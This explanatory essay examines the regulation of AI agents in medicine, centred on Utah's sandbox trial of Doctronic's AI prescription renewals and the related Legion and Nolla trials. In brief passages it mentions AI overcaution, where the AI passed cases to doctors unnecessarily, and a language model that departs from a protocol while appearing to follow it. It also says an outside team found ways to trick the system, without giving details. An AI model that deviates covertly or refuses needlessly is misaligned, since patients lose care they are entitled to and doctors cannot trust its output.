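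Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors and can strike them off, mostly applies its existing standards to AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use it. The Council's prescribing guidance makes a doctor responsible for any prescription she signs, including a repeat of a medicine a colleague started. A British doctor who approved an AI agent's prescription renewals without checking them could therefore face discipline under a rule that long predates such agents.

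But that rule works only when a doctor has signed off on the decision. If the skin cancer system DERM discharges a patient by itself and the lesion turns out to be a melanoma, the Council has no obvious doctor to discipline. The hospital, the manufacturer and the device regulator have to answer for the mistake instead.

The Federation of Medical Regulatory Authorities of Canada (FMRAC) approved a summary statement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Medicine*, in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The federation has promised to keep up with new issues.

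### What agents do in hospitals

The best account of practice comes from Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, who interviewed 20 people in the US between August and December 2025. The interviewees included AI researchers, executives, physicians who also work on AI, a nurse practitioner and a medical student. Nearly all said humans still oversee the systems in use, and one called current systems "0% autonomous".

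Participants said agents had done best at writing notes, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (getting an insurer's agreement before treatment). One said startups choose such work because mistakes do little harm, but a badly completed prior authorisation request could delay someone's chemotherapy.

In clinical uses, a person approved the AI's output before it took effect. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, and she still reviews the settings before they take effect. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on whether five minutes is enough to notice a bad setting.

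Some of the limits came from practical obstacles rather than caution. Ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of the work undone. Other participants blamed liability. One said a surgeon might not trust a tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for the result. A professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be acceptable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room.

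The researchers relied on interviews and found some participants through other participants, so the study is better evidence of what people in the field think than of what hospitals do. Their conclusion that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical settings is too strong, given the eye-screening devices and insulin pumps already in use. The participants were presumably thinking of agents built on language models.

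A hospital can enforce approval through its ordering software. Staff without prescribing rights can typically prepare an order, but it stays a draft until an authorised clinician signs it. If the hospital gives an agent the same permissions as a medical assistant, the agent can fill in the drug and dose but can't send the order. The hospital should then watch for clinicians who sign everything. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, says "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in policies and vendor contracts. It also warns that when the roles are reversed and an agent checks a doctor, the agent may confirm her tentative diagnosis because she proposed it.

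Committees usually make these choices. Cheney lists clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and people who work on health equity as members of the AI committee at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, but no patients. The AMA has published an eight-step guide for such committees, which includes making an executive accountable, evaluating vendors and overseeing the tools (Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*). Doctors also want more control over what administrators buy. Gold (2026) proposed this to the AMA in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, and an AMA committee recommended adopting an amended version.

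### Standing protocols as a model for agents

Hospitals already allow a lot of care without a doctor deciding each case. Under a standing protocol, a nurse can give a flu vaccine after checking that it is safe for the patient, remove a urinary catheter once the patient meets set criteria, or adjust a heparin drip according to a blood test. Pharmacists run clinics where they adjust patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

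Medicare generally lets hospitals use standing orders on four conditions. The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve the orders and review them regularly. The orders must follow recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign the order in the record promptly, but a nurse can act on it before then.

Nurses and pharmacists can do this kind of work well. A 2016 Cochrane review covered 46 studies of prescribing by nurses and pharmacists, nearly all of which compared them with doctors. Results were broadly similar, though after a year the patients of nurses and pharmacists had systolic blood pressure about 5 points lower. Many of these prescribers had considerable freedom, and some gave patients extra attention, so the review can't show how well protocols work on their own. But it does show that good care doesn't always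 require a doctor to approve each prescription.

At first sight, a protocol seems a good model for an agent, because doctors decide once how to treat a certain group of patients, someone else applies the rule, and the hospital knows who wrote it. The agent might even count as working at a physician's direction, as the AMA wants. A protocol for renewing prescriptions could require a visit and a potassium test within the past year, blood pressure in range and no change of dose, all of which software could check in a second.

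Protocols are written for competent people to apply. A nurse giving a flu vaccine will notice that the patient is confused and feverish, even if the protocol only mentions allergies. She can also refuse to give it, and she could lose her licence if she ignores an obvious problem. An AI agent that follows the protocol perfectly may lack these safeguards.

A language model might also depart from the protocol while appearing to follow it. Fixed software that applies the protocol, as in UpDoc's insulin product, would be safer, but the model would still have to accurately pass on what the patient said.

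Standing protocols are a sound model for AI agents when the record contains nearly all the relevant information and the rule requires little judgment, but a poor one when safety depends on what the nurse notices. A hospital could tell which kind a protocol is by checking how often nurses decline to follow it, and why. If nurses turned down 5 percent of renewals that met every written criterion, and were usually right to, an agent following the same criteria would have approved all of those renewals, mostly wrongly.

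### Patients' safety and doctors' incomes

Most of these limits come from doctors, who could lose work and income if AI made decisions without them. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, and the AMA's record offers some evidence that self-interest plays a part.

The June 2026 committee report contains one policy that opposes a Department of Veterans Affairs plan to let advanced practice nurses work independently, and another that supports restricting the ownership of medical practices to physicians. The committee also says the AMA supports state licensing partly because medical boards consist "almost entirely of physicians."

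Nurses, like doctors, hold licences, can explain their decisions to a patient, and can be sued. The usual reasons for keeping a human in charge of AI would therefore allow that human to be a nurse, so the AMA's position on nurses must be a defence of something narrower, namely physicians' control. Its June conditions for AI also protect that control by requiring the treating physician's direction, which a nurse practitioner who runs a rural clinic by herself might not be able to provide.

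Licensing boards have protected their professions before. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board isn't automatically immune from antitrust law. Economists have estimated that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raise the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 percent, and found no sign of better safety.

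But doctors can have a financial interest in a rule and still be right about it. A study of Veterans Affairs emergency departments found that nurse practitioners working without supervision kept patients longer than doctors did, and that their patients had more preventable hospital admissions. This supports the AMA's position on emergency care, while the Cochrane review is evidence against it for managing chronic conditions. The June committee also recommended supporting independent evaluation of unsupervised nurse practitioners' results, which could weaken the AMA's position.

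Concern about AI extends beyond doctors. Public Citizen, which hosts the July letter, is a consumer group with no medical incomes to protect. The companies on the other side have at least as much at stake as doctors do. Doctronic, which is testing AI renewals in Utah, raised $20 million in 2025.

The objection is strongest where the work needs a human supervisor but not necessarily a physician. A pharmacist could supervise an agent that renews prescriptions, and probably knows more about drug interactions than many doctors do. If the AMA insisted on a physician, it should have to show that physicians catch more of the agent's errors than pharmacists do. A clinic could test this by putting the same wrong orders in a pharmacist's queue and a doctor's.

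## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI made by the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. Doctors are to approve every order at first, then be withdrawn in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 6, 2026) describes this as the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

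### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's regulatory sandbox, but it can suspend a rule only if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Both signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic in October 2025. The state has published the contract as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

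The division made three main concessions. It will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal. It relaxed some telehealth rules, so the AI doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient. It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals if she has no direct contact with the patient.

The last concession is hard to reconcile with what the state tells the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says that the licensing standards for these practitioners are unchanged. But once the AI can send orders without prior approval, the named doctor may not have seen an order before it goes out, and the division has agreed not to discipline her for that. A harmed patient could still sue, because the agreement leaves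 legal remedies in place. Federal law and privacy law also still apply, and the state can end the trial at any time. The 12-month contract expired in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the trial could continue only if the office extended it.

### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

The AI is allowed to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. These include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control pills and vitamins. The AI is not allowed to renew prescriptions for controlled substances or injectable drugs, start a new drug or change a dose.

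Suppose the man whose blood-pressure tablets are about to run out lives in Utah and takes lisinopril. According to the agreement and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), his renewal works like this:

1. He confirms that he is in Utah, names the drug and picks a pharmacy. Doctronic has to tell him that he is dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state.
2. He uploads his ID and a selfie.
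3. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches his ID and reads the drug and dose.
4. The software looks him up in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
5. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue lab tests.
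6. If his answers fit the guidelines, the AI recommends renewal. In the first phase, a doctor then approves the order before it goes to the pharmacy, where it arrives marked as coming from an AI. If the answers don't fit, the case goes to a doctor to decide.

The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the order to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The service cost $4 in January, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* now lists it as free.

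Step 5 is the weakest part, because it depends on what the patient knows and chooses to mention. The AI can ask whether he has had his kidney function tested, but it can't get the result from Surescripts or take his blood pressure. A commentary in Drug Topics (2026) points out that the pharmacist can take his blood pressure, so a reading at the counter before each lisinopril renewal could be a cheap improvement.

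### From approval beforehand to sampling

The original agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The second phase protects patients more the sooner the doctor reviews each renewal. If she finds a wrong renewal the next morning, the patient has probably taken one tablet at most. Officials at the Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical licensing board in April that this review must happen "soon after" the prescription is issued (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026), but the agreement sets no deadline.

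The state has since tightened the first phase. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have helped move blood thinners into the second phase. The new rule may still be too loose. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much more dangerous blood thinner. If the groups follow those classes, aspirin renewals could count towards moving apixaban into the second phase.

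The agreement also does little to identify patients who were harmed. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it doesn't have to follow up with patients, apart from satisfaction surveys in the third phase. A woman who bleeds three weeks after a renewal will probably go to the nearest hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

### What the 91 and 97 percent figures measure

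In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor, for example when the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, she wanted more information first.

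The higher figure comes from a second round of review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

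| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought this was overcautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is generous because no second doctor reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If a second doctor had reviewed them and also queried 9 percent, two doctors would have supported only about 83 percent of the AI's recommendations. The 91 percent figure is therefore the better summary of how often a doctor accepted the AI's recommendation.

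The doctors who reviewed the cases worked with Doctronic, which wants the trial to succeed. That doesn't prove they were lenient, and they queried one recommendation in eleven, but the state was right to start an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, lists third-party checks of the company's data among the improvements to the trial.

According to the slides, the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable defence of the 91 percent, since no system can agree with everyone when doctors disagree among themselves, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about fainting, both it and the doctor could approve the same bad renewal, and the case would count as agreement. In a meeting recorded in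 State of Utah minutes, Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, similarly said that the AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out. Doctors also tend to go along with an AI's recommendation when they see it before forming their own view.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of reported serious incidents is much stronger evidence that the AI and doctors are safe together than that the AI is safe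 alone, because a doctor could stop any order she thought was dangerous.

### What a small trial can show

If doctors review 250 of the AI's decisions and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate is p, the chance of 250 decisions in a row without a serious error is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1.2 percent. The rule of thumb for reviews that find no errors, three divided by the number of cases, gives the same answer.

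A rate of 1.2 percent would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The real rate is probably far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it. If the AI made a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals, it would have a 78 percent chance of completing 250 without one.

| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (first phase) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
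| 1,250 (first and second phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To show that the AI makes a serious error in no more than one renewal in 10,000, doctors would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding one. If they found one, they would have to review about 47,000 in total. In the third phase, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals, so Doctronic would have to process 300,000 to 600,000 before they had checked 30,000.

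These numbers hold only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, a rate of 2.4 percent is still plausible after 250 clean reviews. The cases must also resemble future ones, but the people who try an AI service in its first months may be healthier or better with computers than those who come later.

It also assumes that the AI stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been overcautious. If tuning turned all 87 of those cases per 1,000 into approvals, they would make up about 11 percent of the new total of approvals. The old version didn't approve these cases, so its clean record would be little evidence that approving them is safe. The state seems to understand the danger. According to TechTarget, the data sheet describes overcaution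 as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office isn't rushing to reduce it.

A small trial can still reveal frequent problems, such as an AI that misreads pill bottles or ignores overdue tests. If an error occurs 5 percent of the time and reviewers can recognise it, they would almost certainly find it within 250 cases. But 250 approvals would not prove that rare disasters won't happen.

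There was even less evidence before the launch. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The study didn't test renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the trial began.

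### The licensing board asks for a halt

The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that each renewal "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment may spend years on an outdated treatment.

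Smith, a family doctor, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which the AI may renew but which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a licensed physician reviewed every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. That was a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but the board also objected to the later stage, when nobody reviews an order before it goes out. For that stage, the state relied on the promise that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but the original agreement sets no threshold for how often Doctronic must agree with doctors.

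Officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that letters like this one should come out of public meetings. Relations have since improved. The board now has an AI working group that meets with the office, and the state has asked it to help assess about 40 proposals for new trials.

Other critics mostly share the board's view of renewals. The American College of Physicians warned the board's chair in a letter that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, and objected to an AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen points out in its letter to the federation of medical boards that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under several trial designs.

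In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who also advises the state on AI, warns that patients could miss other care even if the AI makes every renewal correctly. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in, and they may then check for other problems or offer preventive care such as cancer screening. Agreement rates don't measure missed care, so the state would have to compare how often patients see a doctor before and after they start using the service.

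### Should the AI have to see the patient's record?

Many critics objected that the AI works without the patient's medical record. In a memorandum dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options. The first would let the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps, but let patients decline and record their reasons. The third would change nothing. The office chose the second option.

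The memorandum openly describes what the AI can't see. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, while a medical record may also contain lab results, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a note that another doctor stopped the drug. The office concedes that missing information matters most in the long-term care of chronic illness, which is the care Doctronic provides.

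Its defence is that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without this information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals without studying each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. If the state required the AI to see a full record, it would be holding the AI to a standard that these services don't meet.

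The comparison with pharmacists is apt, but their emergency refill power is a weak precedent. It covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the patient is usually standing at the counter. A service that can renew the same drug for 90 days at a time has more opportunity to miss a slow change, such as failing kidneys.

The drug list includes lisinopril, the diuretic furosemide and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and doctors normally use blood tests to monitor patients on all three. Under the memorandum, patients need a recent blood test to keep renewing chlorthalidone, another diuretic on the list. These examples contradict the office's further argument that a full record would add little because the list excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring. An intermediate rule would require a recent lab result for the drugs where it matters and let patients renew allergy tablets without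 one.

The office moved in this direction for the riskiest drugs. It proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel answer specific questions about bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers, and that any "yes" send them to a doctor. They would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current lab results on file. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with the headache drug butalbital. The critics failed to stop the trial but seem to have made it safer, since the office credits members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards with raising these concerns.

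The memorandum also dealt with liability. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the trial. The state now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that covers AI.

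### The defence from access and cost

Supporters of the trial argue that delay is dangerous too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Someone who has just moved to a rural county might wait weeks for an appointment to renew a prescription. An AI could renew it in minutes and is free for now, while Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor.

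Both the company and the state cite an estimate that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed account for 125,000 deaths a year in the US and at least $100 billion in costs. Faster renewals could address only part of this problem. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of it comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, but he included people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. Many others stop taking tablets because of side effects or because they feel fine.

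Three months in, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about patients who liked being able to use the service at night or in another language. It plans to measure most benefits in later phases. Leaving them until later makes sense for safety, but the state may have to decide whether to remove the doctor before it knows what patients would gain. Patients in the first phase already get some of the benefit, because they avoid the appointment even though a doctor approves the prescription. So the state could measure now whether they run out of tablets less often than similar patients who don't use the service.

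If most of the benefit comes from skipping the appointment, there is less reason to remove the doctor's review as well. The case for removing it would then depend on its cost and on how quickly Doctronic's doctors can work through the queue. The state could publish both figures.

### A new judgement or an old one?

Much of the dispute is about whether a renewal is a new clinical judgement or the continuation of an old one. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks" and notes that clinicians often approve them without contacting the patient. If renewals are only administrative, it matters little whether a person or a machine does them.

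But the same proposal promises an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", and the state acknowledges in its memorandum that Doctronic is in effect exercising clinical judgement. Neither would be necessary if renewing a prescription were a purely clerical task. Doctors often approve renewals without looking closely because they are busy, but the decision still requires judgement.

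The trial's results also support the board on this point. In about 19 percent of requests, the AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with that decision. In another 6 or 7 percent, the AI recommended renewal but the first doctor wanted to know more. So in roughly a quarter of requests, a doctor thought the case needed something beyond the AI's standard questions.

The other three-quarters of renewals support Doctronic. Renewing a prescription is a narrower decision than writing the first one, because the prescriber has to judge only whether anything has changed that should stop the patient from continuing. Usually nothing has. Each renewal still needs a new judgement, so it isn't clerical work, but the judgement is often easy. An AI that reliably recognised the harder quarter could take over the rest. The trial hasn't yet shown that Doctronic's AI can do this, because the doctors saw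 only the information the AI had asked for.

### Legion, August AI and Nolla

Utah has approved more trials since, and their rules are stricter in some ways. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance, and must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

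Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Legion's has pass marks. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase. Doctronic's rate of 91 percent would mean about 22, and even its 97 percent would fall short. But a high pass mark gives the company's doctors a reason to agree with the AI. The agreement rate also counts a missed suicide risk the same as a minor disagreement over a lab test.

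August AI's trial also covers renewals, with a doctor reviewing each one at first. Expect Fitness's trial involves physical therapy instead of drugs.

Nolla Health's AI goes further than any of the renewal services, because it can diagnose a patient and recommend a first prescription. It treats only acne, and only with treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. In the first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The trial can move to weekly reviews after the fact only if the AI agrees with doctors at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a mandatory exclusion. A severe adverse event would bring back full human review.

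| Trial | What the AI may do | Approval in the first phase | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | One doctor | 250 prescriptions in the drug group and the state's approval |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric drugs | One doctor | Over 98% agreement in 250 cases |
| Nolla | Diagnose acne and start skin treatments | Two doctors | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed exclusions |

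First prescriptions are generally riskier than renewals, and Utah treats them that way. But Nolla's AI, which prescribes acne cream, arguably has a safer task than Doctronic's, which renews drugs such as the blood thinner apixaban. If Nolla's AI prescribes the wrong cream, the patient will probably see a rash and stop using it. If Doctronic's AI renews apixaban for someone with an undetected ulcer, the first sign of the mistake may be a serious bleed. On those grounds, Utah would do better to require the second doctor for blood thinners than for acne cream.
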